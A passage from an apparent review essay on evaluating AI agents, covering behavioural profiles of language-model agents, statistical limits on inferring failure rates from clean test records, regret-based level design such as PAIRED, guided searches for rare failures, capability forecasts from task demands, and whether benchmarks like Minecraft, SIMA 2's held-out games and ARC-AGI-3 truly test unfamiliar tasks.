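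Shah's predictions are also more useful than the catalogue because they can turn out to be wrong. The catalogue entry "shows glimpses of tool use" is compatible with almost anything the agent might do in the next scene.

### Recognising an agent is easier than predicting it

In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) test behavioural descriptions of language models much more systematically. They describe agents on 23 scales, such as when an agent asks the user questions and whether it admits uncertainty. They developed the scales from 408 recorded runs of eight models on 17 everyday tasks, then applied them to 408 runs on 17 new tasks. A simple classifier, given the labels for a run on a task it hadn't trained on, picked the right model out of two 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

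This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something that carries over to new tasks. But recognising a model from its behaviour is different from predicting that behaviour. Suppose one model asks a question before answering in 70% of tasks and another does so in 20%. With 23 differences of this kind, the models are easy to tell apart, but a prediction that the first model will ask a question in the next task will still be wrong 30% of the time. The held-out tasks are also the same general kind as the original ones, with the same four tools and a simulated user.

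In a larger comparison of 18 models on 86 tasks, Song and colleagues found that profiles built from separate sets of tasks still identified the models. Asking the models about their own habits worked much less well, since their answers matched what they most often did on only about half of the scales. Profiles don't always carry over within a model family. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, the GPT-5.6 models had an average similarity of 0.93, but the Claude models had only 0.77, slightly below the average of 0.80 for all pairs. A catalogue of one model's behaviour may therefore predict its successor's behaviour poorly.

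Researchers disagree about what such a profile describes. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which measures traits from a large and varied set of real agent runs, treats the profile as a property of the model. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) argues for testing the agent together with its environment. Song and colleagues' results give some support to both views. The profiles were stable across tasks, but instructions in the prompt easily changed some habits and barely affected others. A forecast for a new setting would need to distinguish between these two kinds of habit.

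Brown and Young's maze study, described earlier, comes closer to a real test of prediction because the researchers forecast agents' choices between pairs of objects that they had set aside. But those pairs differed from the others only in known ways, since the researchers had chosen the colours and shapes.

### How much behaviour can rule out

There is a mathematical limit to what anyone can infer from behaviour alone. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent chooses whatever is best according to its internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's choices in the familiar environment. They then ask which choices an observer can rule out after someone changes the environment.

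In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the familiar environment, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. For these patients, B always works and A works half the time. If every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy, nothing changes for the original 40%. For the other 60%, the observer has never seen how either treatment works with healthy blood pressure, and the AI's internal model could contain any answer.

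The AI may therefore expect B to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose. To rule out A, the lowest possible figure for B has to exceed the highest possible figure for A:

*P*<sub>B</sub>(healthy and works) > *P*<sub>A</sub>(healthy and works) + 1 − *P*(healthy).

Here that would require 0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6, which is false. If 90% of patients had started with healthy blood pressure, the condition would be 0.90 > 0.45 + 0.10, which is true, so the AI would not choose A.

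As the new situation becomes rarer in the familiar environment, *P*(healthy) approaches zero and both ranges widen until they run from 0% to 100%. A world without ramps is such a situation for the XLand agent, because the training generator never produces one. Under Bellot and colleagues' assumptions, watching the agent in ordinary XLand worlds could not rule out any choice it might make in a world without ramps, however long the observation lasted. An observer would also need other information, such as knowledge of how the network works or the result of a trial without ramps.

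## Can failures outside a fixed test set be found or forecast?

Evaluators can search for tasks on which an agent fails, or use its past results to forecast whether it will succeed on a task it hasn't tried, though watching it in familiar worlds can't establish what it will do in an unfamiliar one. Either approach has to improve on the simplest evidence, a series of random tests without a single failure.

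### What a clean record proves

Let *f* be the share of a generator's tasks on which the agent fails. It passes one random task with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent tasks with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

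When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is almost exactly −*f*, which gives

*f* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if an agent completes *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, *n* trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time.

For XLand's 1,678 pairs of a world and a game, 3/*n* is about 0.0018, the 0.18% given earlier. The designers balanced different kinds of game, and the bound still holds for that mixture, because a record with no failures is even less likely when the failure rate differs between kinds than when every kind has the average rate.

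For games that defeat the agent whoever else is playing, *n* is the number of pairs, 1,678. Each pair appears with seven co-players, and such a game would make all seven tasks fail together, so passing one of them makes the other six nearly uninformative. Treating all 11,746 test tasks as independent would give a bound of 0.026%, seven times lower than the bound from 1,678 pairs.

For failures caused by an unusual co-player, *n* is only 7. Even if DeepMind had drawn the seven at random from all the co-players the agent might meet, solving (1 − *f*)<sup>7</sup> = 0.05 gives *f* = 0.35. Seeing no failures with those seven would then be compatible with up to 35% of all co-players making the agent fail.

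The bound also depends on the tasks continuing to come from the same source. Let *p(c)* be the probability that the old source gives to task *c*, *q(c)* the probability under a new source, and *f(c)* the agent's chance of failing on that task. If no task is more than *k* times as likely under the new source as under the old one, then

Σ *q(c)* · *f(c)* ≤ *k* × Σ *p(c)* · *f(c)*.

The failure rate can therefore rise by a factor of up to *k*. With 1,678 clean tests and *k* = 100, the bound rises from 0.18% to 18%. If the new source can produce a task that the old one never does, no value of *k* is large enough, so there is no bound. The inescapable chasm was such a task for the first XLand agent.

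Even when the source of test cases stays the same, random testing takes a very large number of trials if failures have to be very rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company that considers one crash bad enough to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving, so it needs a crash rate below one per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, it would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident of meeting that target.

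### Levels that another agent can solve

If evaluators can't run more tests, they can choose harder ones, for example by having a program build the levels on which the agent scores lowest. But the program can lower the score by building levels that no agent could solve, such as a maze with the exit walled off.

Regret avoids this problem by comparing the agent with the best that any policy could do on the same level:

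*Regret(π, c)* = best achievable return on *c* − *R(π, c)*.

If reaching the exit gives a return of 1, regret is 0 − 0 = 0 in an impossible maze, 1 − 1 = 0 in a maze the agent always solves, and 1 − 0 = 1 in a solvable maze the agent always fails.

The best achievable return is usually unknown, because finding it requires an optimal policy for every level. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, which uses a second agent as a stand-in for the optimal policy. PAIRED trains three networks together: a designer that builds mazes, the main agent, and the second agent.

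In each round, the designer places the starting point, then the goal, then the obstacles one by one. Both agents play the finished maze several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the main agent's average return. Training rewards the designer and the second agent for making this number large, and the main agent for making it small.

Using the second agent's best return instead of its average makes the regret estimate more accurate. Suppose both agents solve a maze half the time, so the main agent's true regret is 0.5. Comparing their averages would give an estimate of zero. But the second agent succeeds at least once in four attempts with probability 15/16, so using its best return gives an average estimate of 15/16 − 1/2, or about 0.44.

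The designer also has an incentive to start with easy mazes. If faster solutions earn more, the second agent's return is highest in the easiest maze that the main agent still fails. Once the main agent learns to solve it, the designer has to build a harder maze.

Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. PAIRED agents solved the Labyrinth maze in 40% of attempts and the one called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a designer that only tried to lower their return solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random mazes never solved either. These figures are rough because they come from five training runs with ten attempts each. Mediratta and colleagues reported worse results for PAIRED on mazes with the same names.

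PAIRED also has a theoretical guarantee that the main agent will have the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches a point where neither it nor the other two networks acting together could do better by changing. But Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that nothing ensures training gets there, and they think this is unlikely with neural networks on both sides. Their alternative adjusts how often the agent trains on each level in a fixed list. They prove that it reaches a point where neither side can gain much from a small change, though their practical version drops some of the proof's assumptions.

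PAIRED is a training method, but evaluators could adapt it to test a finished agent by freezing the main agent and continuing to train the other two networks. Each maze they found would reveal a genuine failure, because the second agent would have solved it. But the search would miss any weakness the two agents share. If both fall into a chasm, the estimated regret is zero, as it is for an impossible level.

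High regret doesn't always mean the agent has a fault, either. A maze might fork with no clue about which branch leads to the exit and allow time to try only one. The best policy for that particular maze always takes the correct branch, but an agent seeing the fork for the first time can only guess. Its regret is 0.5, and no amount of training on such mazes would reduce it.

### A search that returns solved levels

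Many later methods, including prioritised level replay and ACCEL, estimate regret from the main agent's own results, without a second agent. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined the two most common estimates. One is the highest return the agent has earned on a level minus the return its network predicts. The other measures how much better the agent's results were than its network predicted, ignoring any that were worse. Both depend on the network's predictions being good.

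The researchers tested the estimates in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that senses nearby obstacles with a laser scanner. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly by success rate from levels the robot almost never solved to levels it almost always solved. On solvable levels, a good estimate of regret should fall as the success rate rises, but the first estimate rose slightly. The second weakly favoured levels that the robot solved only some of the time, but it was so noisy that many solved levels scored just as high.

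The effect on training was large. Prioritised replay and ACCEL store high-scoring levels for the robot to practise on. Its average success rate on the stored levels was between 84% and 97%, depending on the method and the estimate. The methods were supposed to train the robot on its weaknesses, but they had mostly stored levels it could already solve.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the network predicts badly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. Regret itself does not seem to be the problem. When they trained only on solvable levels and scored them by failure rate, which is close to the true regret on such levels, the robot did about as well as with the best practical method. Scoring by failure rate worked poorly when the generator could also produce impossible levels, because it favoured those.

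The best practical method was their own, SFL, which was also part of the robot-dog benchmark discussed earlier. It runs the agent on thousands of random levels and ranks them by *s* × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the agent's success rate on the level. A level solved half the time scores 0.25, and one solved nine times in ten scores 0.09. On average, the agent solved the levels SFL chose 59% of the time.

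This score is useful for training because an agent can learn most from levels it sometimes solves, but it is a poor guide for testing. A level the agent always fails scores zero, the same as one it always solves, so the score does not reveal the consistent failures that an evaluator most needs to find.

For testing, Rutherford and colleagues went back to random sampling. They drew 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones on which each agent did worst, and reran the agent on those to avoid the bias in worst-level scores described earlier. In JaxNav, agents from the different training methods had similar average success rates, but those trained with SFL did clearly better on their worst levels. A sample of this size would probably still miss a failure that occurs on only one level in 100,000.

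### Clues from earlier versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues used two simulations to look for rare failures without running hundreds of thousands of tests. In one, a car drives around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid figure starts in a random standing pose and fails if it falls over. Each humanoid agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and the median agent then fell only once per 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, having a 95% chance of seeing a fall would take about 330,000 random tests, more than the number of training episodes.

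Such rare failures give a search almost nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a second network on records from earlier in training, when the agents failed much more often. This network predicts the risk of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. For the car, the starting conditions are 12 numbers describing the track.

The search then drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the finished agent only on the track or pose with the highest predicted risk. It repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find a failure, for the median of five agents.

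| Simulation | Random tests | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, this reduced the average search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the risk predictor. A simpler method, replaying the starting poses that had caused falls during training, needed about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for the median agent. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to cope with those poses but still fell from others.

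The guided search works only if the finished agent fails in roughly the same ways as its earlier versions. That is plausible for failures such as losing balance or taking a bend too fast. The search wouldn't work for the CoinRun agent that runs right instead of seeking the coin. That agent's training records would contain many deaths from saws and chasms but no level where running right was a mistake, so the search would favour levels full of saws and chasms. The search also chooses only from starting conditions that the generator produces, so it can find rare failures within the generator's range but none outside it.

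### From failures to a failure rate

The guided search made the humanoid fall about once in 33 episodes, but under random testing it fell once in 110,000. Finding a failure by searching shows that the agent can fail, but it doesn't measure how often the agent will fail.

If evaluators know how often each starting condition occurs, they can correct for the search's bias by weighting the results. Each test gets the weight

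*w(x)* = *p(x)* / *q(x)*,

where *p(x)* is the probability of starting condition *x* in normal use and *q(x)* is its probability in the search. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests, divided by the total number of tests.

Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and evaluators use hairpin tracks for half of 1,000 tests. Each hairpin test has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If the car crashes on 100 of the hairpin tracks and on no others, the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.2%, compared with 10% without the weights.

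Uesato and colleagues used this correction with a milder version of their search, which favours risky starting conditions but still tries the others. They measured how many episodes they needed to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. The driving task needed 750 episodes instead of the 11,000 needed with random tests, and the humanoid task needed 15,000 instead of 510,000.

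The method also helped in choosing among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the test could not rank those 36. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so picking the latest version would not have been a good alternative. The version chosen by the weighted search was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

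The correction will usually underestimate the failure rate if the risk predictor wrongly marks some dangerous tracks as safe, because the search then rarely tries them. More importantly, the weights require *p(x)*. Researchers know it for a track generator they wrote themselves, but nobody can say how probable a PAIRED maze is in "normal use", or how often a household robot will meet a particular arrangement of furniture. In such cases, a search can prove that failures exist but not how often they occur. The rule of three doesn't apply when a search finds no failures, because its tests are not a random sample of the tasks the agent will face.

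### Forecasting one task from its demands

Evaluators often need to know whether an agent will succeed at a particular task, which they can't learn from a search for failures or a failure rate. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) forecast this with models called measurement layouts, which compare what a task demands with what the agent has shown it can do.

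Their first layout covers 69 simple Animal-AI tasks, in which the player has to reach a reward. It describes each task by four features: the reward's distance, its size, whether it starts behind the player, and whether it is to the left or right. It describes each agent by a navigation ability, a visual ability, a preference for one side and a noise level. The link between them is the logistic function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), which is 0.5 when *x* is zero and approaches 1 as *x* grows:

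*navigation* = σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + *behind*/2) + side preference × *side*)

*vision* = σ(visual ability − smallness of the reward)

*P*(success) = (1 − noise) × *navigation* × *vision* + noise × *b*.

*Behind* is 1 for a reward behind the player, 0.5 for one off to the side and 0 for one in front. *Side* is −1 for left, 1 for right and 0 for centre. The constant *b* is 1 minus the agent's average success rate. *Navigation* and *vision* are multiplied because an agent that lacks one can't make up for it with the other.

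A statistical program estimates an agent's abilities by finding the values that best explain its pattern of successes and failures, without assuming anything about those abilities beforehand. It needs only that agent's results. For Juohmaru, a competition entrant that succeeded on 54% of the tasks, it inferred a navigation ability of 2.50, a visual ability of 0.92 and a noise level of 0.26.

These values give a forecast for any combination of the four features. Suppose the reward has a smallness of 0.5 (on a scale up to 1.9) and is straight ahead at a distance of 1. *Navigation* is then σ(2.50 − 1) = 0.82 and *vision* is σ(0.92 − 0.5) = 0.60. The forecast is 0.74 × 0.82 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.46, or about 48%. If the same reward is directly behind Juohmaru at a distance of 4, *navigation* drops to σ(2.50 − 6) = 0.03 and the forecast drops to 13%. The agent's average would give 54% for both tasks.

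The difference between the two forecasts is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, which are probably too low. The published formula caps *vision* at σ(1.9) = 0.87, but several entrants succeeded on 99% of the tasks, so the program presumably rescales the numbers in a way the paper doesn't mention.

A layout can also reveal weaknesses that an average hides. The entrant Thursday succeeded on only 30% of the tasks and had an estimated preference of 1.14 for the right, with a wide margin of error. Given its navigation ability of 0.71, the same formula puts its *navigation* for a reward at a distance of 1 at 0.65 on the right and 0.16 on the left.

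Zhou and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. They rate a problem's demands on 18 scales, mostly from 0 to 5, and define a model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time. They estimate each ability using only problems on which no other demand is higher, so that other demands don't distort the result. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. In an illustration from the paper, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a problem with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand is two levels above its ability.

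Because the same scales apply to any written problem, results from one benchmark can inform forecasts for another. Zhou and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 problems from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. For their main forecasts, they trained a separate predictor for each language model instead of using the ability levels directly. Each predictor estimates the model's chance of success from a problem's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

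### Inside and outside the fitted range

Burden and colleagues checked their forecasts by holding out a random fifth of the tasks, fitting the layout to the rest, and repeating this 15 times. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). For agents that succeeded on between 20% and 70% of the tasks, the layout gave better forecasts than the agent's average success rate. For agents that nearly always succeed or fail, the average is already hard to improve on.

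The held-out tasks have the same range of distances and reward sizes as the others, so they test the forecasts only within the fitted range. Beyond it, the forecasts can be badly wrong. No reward was more than 5.3 units away, so the program can't assign a navigation ability above 5.3, however good the agent is. The best entrants got about 4.8. For a reward 10 units away, the formula gives such an agent a *navigation* of σ(4.8 − 10), or about 0.5%. That forecast is so low only because the tests had no distant rewards, and the results contain no evidence that the agent would fail.

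Zhou and colleagues tested their predictors on unfamiliar material more directly, by leaving out whole tasks and then whole benchmarks. They report AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen problem that the model solved above a randomly chosen one that it failed. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does predicting the model's average for every problem. The table compares their method with two others that read the text of the problem itself. The figures are averages over 15 language models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

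| Problems held out | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On random held-out problems, a fine-tuned language model predicts results as well as the demand ratings do. On new benchmarks, the ratings are clearly better than the language model, and the word embeddings do slightly worse than guessing. The ratings also become less accurate on new benchmarks, mainly at telling which problems a model will solve, and the drop is larger for models that reason step by step. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC falls from 0.853 on random problems to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it falls only from 0.882 to 0.826. The predicted probabilities stay close to the observed success rates on average, with a typical error of about 1 percentage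 point on random problems and 4 on new benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this decline to gaps in their collection, since some benchmarks combine demands in ways that are rare in the others. They expect wider coverage to restore the accuracy, but they haven't tested this. The collection also has few very hard problems. When they fit an ability curve, they add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half of the total weight. An estimated ability above 5 therefore depends partly on that assumption, much as the navigation scores depend on the longest distance tested.

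### Features that nobody listed

All these methods describe a task by a fixed list of features. PAIRED's designer can move the start, the goal and the obstacles, but it can't change the physics. The driving predictor takes 12 numbers as input, the Animal-AI layout uses four features, and the scales for language models omit navigation. Two tasks with the same description get the same forecast, so Juohmaru's forecast would stay at 48% even with a sheet of glass between it and the reward.

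In a second experiment, Burden and colleagues measured the effect of an incomplete list, using 2,188 Animal-AI tasks on object permanence and the skills it depends on, such as using ramps and avoiding lava. One team invented 30 artificial agents with known strengths and weaknesses and simulated their results. The other team built a layout and tried to work out each agent's abilities without knowing how the first team had designed the agents. The second team described about three quarters of the agents correctly.

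On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in the estimate of object permanence was 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout, and 0.28 across all 30 agents. One agent could reliably find hidden rewards only in tasks where the reward drops behind one of several barriers. The layout had no feature for the type of task, so the agent's failures on other tasks showed up in the estimates as weak object permanence and trouble with platforms.

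Two other agents went to the place where they had last seen the reward. They succeeded on 99% and 94% of the tasks, and the layout's estimate of their object permanence matched that of a perfect agent. This strategy leads them into lava in the tasks based on the chick experiment, but those made up only 36 of the 586 tasks that required object permanence. The layout would have wrongly predicted that both agents would succeed in a world full of such tasks, where they would almost certainly fail.

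Some predictors can detect an unfamiliar value of a feature they already use. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid predictor raises its risk estimate for a pose unlike any in its records, and a program could easily flag a reward farther away than any in the tests. Neither gives a warning when the difference is in a feature it does not use.

Adding a feature to the list helps only if the results come from worlds that differ in that feature. A layout for the first XLand agent could have included whether a player can climb out of a chasm, but only results from worlds with an inescapable chasm could have shown what difference that makes.

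## What counts as held out for an agent pretrained on internet data?

XLand's designers generated every training game themselves, so a program could compare those games with the test games and reject any match. Nobody can do this for an agent built on a language model, because the model is first pretrained to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes walkthroughs, wikis, source code and forum posts about many games, and outsiders rarely know which ones.

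Success on a new seed is weaker evidence of generalization when the agent was pretrained on internet data. A random Minecraft world has caves and villages that no one has visited, so it counts as a fresh level, the mildest kind of held-out task. But the recipe for an iron pickaxe is the same in every world, and a model that has read it doesn't have to discover it. Evaluators therefore need to check separately whether the layout, the rules, the goal and the format of the test are new to the agent.

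A model can be familiar with the kind of task in a test even if the test itself is secret. The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, and the earlier versions use coloured grids written as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the latest version, describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on these puzzles. The prompt did not include the benchmark's name or the colour each number stood for, yet the model correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, so it had evidently seen plenty of ARC data.

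Knowing the colours doesn't solve a puzzle, and the official test puzzles were private. The foundation suspects that models benefit indirectly, through training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. If the private puzzles are of the same kind as the public ones, little in them will be new to the model after that much practice. XLand's rule had the same weakness because it excluded only exact matches.

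### Minecraft and the game nobody has seen

In 2026 Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and several colleagues argued that language models are poor at learning unfamiliar games. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes them as writing that when a model faces a game it hasn't seen, "the result is almost certain failure". They argue that this is because game designers rely on human intuition and common sense, which people acquire over years of handling real objects.

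Some of the evidence in the article concerns agents that start with no knowledge. A curiosity-driven reinforcement-learning agent may need four million keyboard actions, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even new mechanics in under ten hours. This slowness is weak evidence about how an agent pretrained on internet data would perform.

In October, four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon finished Minecraft (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*). They started in a random world with one goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon, which takes a long chain of steps from gathering wood to finding an underground portal. The agents played by writing short programs for Mineflayer, a standard library for controlling Minecraft characters, and reading the text it returned. They divided the work through the game's chat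 and kept shared notes. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

This took impressive planning and coordination, but it doesn't test Togelius's claim, because Minecraft is one of the most thoroughly documented games in the world. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the model knows a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer, and that the run doesn't test play in a game it has never seen. Nobody gave the agents a strategy, yet they used tricks that many human players know. They built shelters two blocks high, too low for the Endermen they were hunting, which are nearly three blocks tall. They also located the portal to within 43 metres by throwing two Eyes of Ender from different places and calculating where the flight paths crossed. The researchers found no sign that the agents used their web search during the game, so the agents probably relied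 on what the model had learned in training.

The model didn't always use such knowledge promptly. Almost any guide to the dragon fight explains that ten crystals heal the dragon, but about 21 hours passed before an agent pointed this out. By then the dragon had been winning for about eight hours. The result alone doesn't show whether the agent remembered the crystals' role or inferred it from the dragon's health.

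A modified Minecraft could test how much the agents' success depends on prior knowledge of the rules. Researchers could rename the items, shuffle the recipes and let something other than crystals heal the dragon, while keeping the same library, agents and difficulty setting. Prior knowledge would matter little if the team still won in about 30 hours, but it would explain most of the original success if the team still lacked a usable pickaxe after a week.

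The run is also weak evidence of reliability. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any success rate above 5%. Two community projects had reported dragon kills in the preceding weeks, so the feat wasn't a fluke, but one project used ready-made high-level tools and the other used a fixed world with peaceful monsters. Mineflayer also gave the Gemini team help that human players don't get, by reporting the exact position of nearby blocks, even behind solid rock, and planning routes around obstacles.

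Togelius and colleagues propose a test in which a model would have to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store after no more playing time than a person needs, without earlier training on them. The last condition is the hardest to meet because popular games attract the most guides, so a pretrained model has probably read about most of the list. Only games released after the model's training data ends would be held out, and even those often borrow their rules from older games.

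### Held out from which training?

A game can be new to an agent in one respect and familiar in another, as with Google DeepMind's SIMA 2. The agent sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. *SIMA 2* (2025), its technical report, describes how a small Gemini model was trained further on recordings of people playing, and then with reinforcement learning. This training covered three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim.

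SIMA 2's developers held out two games for evaluation. In ASKA, the player builds a Viking village. For Minecraft, they used 50 tasks from the MineDojo benchmark, each with 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2 outperformed its predecessor by over 10% in both games. In Minecraft, it had some success on 26 of the 50 tasks, while its predecessor succeeded at only two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

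Counting the categories an agent completes resembles XLand's participation score and can make an unreliable agent look good. If a single success in 15 attempts is enough to complete a category, an agent that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 79% chance of completing it (1 − 0.9¹⁵).

SIMA 2's gameplay training did not include Minecraft, but Gemini had read about the game. The SIMA 2 report acknowledges this and presents MineDojo as a test of whether the agent can use that knowledge. This is a real test because knowing about a game is very different from playing it through a screen, and SIMA 2 had to transfer its skill with the controls to Minecraft. Without the gameplay training, the small Gemini model succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%.

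ASKA is a better test of unfamiliar rules. It went on sale in an early version in June 2024, so less had been written about it, though it is new only to a model whose training data ends before then. ASKA is a Viking survival game, like Valheim, and the report notes that it shares many high-level skills with the training games, such as gathering resources and crafting.

For comparison, the developers recruited people who played video games but had never played these two. They counted only first attempts, because people learn the basics of a game within two or three tasks. People succeeded on about 19% of a sample of 16 MineDojo tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. According to the report, SIMA 2's first attempts are approaching that level, but a direct comparison calls for caution because people more often ran out of time, while the agent more often explored badly. In Minecraft, the people were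 also new to the game, while the agent's underlying model had been pretrained on material about it.

The most unusual tests used Genie 3, a model that generates a world from a text description or a picture and updates it as the player moves. Because each world is generated on demand, the agent's pretraining data can't include a guide to it. SIMA 2 found its way to points of interest in a variety of photorealistic towns and landscapes, although its gameplay training had used only games and research simulations. These first tests were qualitative, with no success rates, and concentrated on navigation. The scenes also contained familiar kinds of objects, and an agent that can already recognise a red mushroom in a photograph will find one more easily in a new world.

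In a later experiment, SIMA 2 practised in generated towns and was then tested in natural landscapes. A Gemini model scored its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the held-out ones. This is some evidence that practice in towns helps in natural landscapes, but the agent is also built on a Gemini model. If the agent and the scorer misjudge the same thing, the scores won't show it, just as PAIRED can't find a weakness that its two agents share.

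SIMA 2 also practised in ASKA, with Gemini again scoring it. At first it succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but it eventually scored above 50 on all of them. After this practice, ASKA was no longer held out for this agent, so the later scores measure how well it learns from practice.

### Games built to be unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is designed to make the rules and goals themselves new. The player is not told the rules or how to win. Each game is turn-based and appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to select a cell.

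The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own game studio to build the games by hand. The designers could use only ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". They also tried to make each game unlike existing games and unlike the others in the set. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

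Each game has several levels, and the first teaches the basics. A program playing at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except for some of the easy first levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, though a typical person might finish far fewer of them.

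Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55, called semi-private, are used to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and used for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so practising on the public set helps only to a limited extent. This separates the test games from the practice games more strongly than hiding a random sample of similar puzzles would.

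### Scoring the cost of learning

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes, including those it spends working out the rules. For level *l*, let *h*<sub>l</sub> be the number of actions taken by roughly the median person among those who finished it, and *a*<sub>l</sub> the number taken by the agent. The level score is

*S*<sub>l</sub> = min(1.15, *h*<sub>l</sub> / *a*<sub>l</sub>)²,

or 0 if the agent doesn't finish. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the person gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, the score is

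*E* = min[ (1 + … + *k*) / (1 + … + *n*), Σ *l* · *S*<sub>l</sub> / (1 + … + *n*) ].

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others.

Suppose a game has five levels, and the human baseline for the first three is 10, 20 and 30 actions. An agent finishes them in 10, 40 and 60 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 0.15, or 15%, even though it completed three of the five levels.

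This rule is harsh, but counting actions separates an agent that learns an unfamiliar game's rules from a program that tries everything and may eventually stumble on the solution. A low score could mean slow learning or no learning, so one also needs the number of levels completed.

### From half a per cent to nearly everything

At launch, the best model scored 0.50%. If the games had five levels each, that would equal the credit for finishing only the first level, at human efficiency, in about four of the 55 games. Within six months, the scores looked completely different:

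| Date in 2026 | System | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its written notes | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, also keeping its hidden reasoning | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| December | Competition winner, Tufa Labs | Fully private | 72.56% |

The spring result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September results from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the competition result and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 100% in the more generous set-up. Competition entries faced much tighter limits. They ran offline on one graphics processor for at most nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026).

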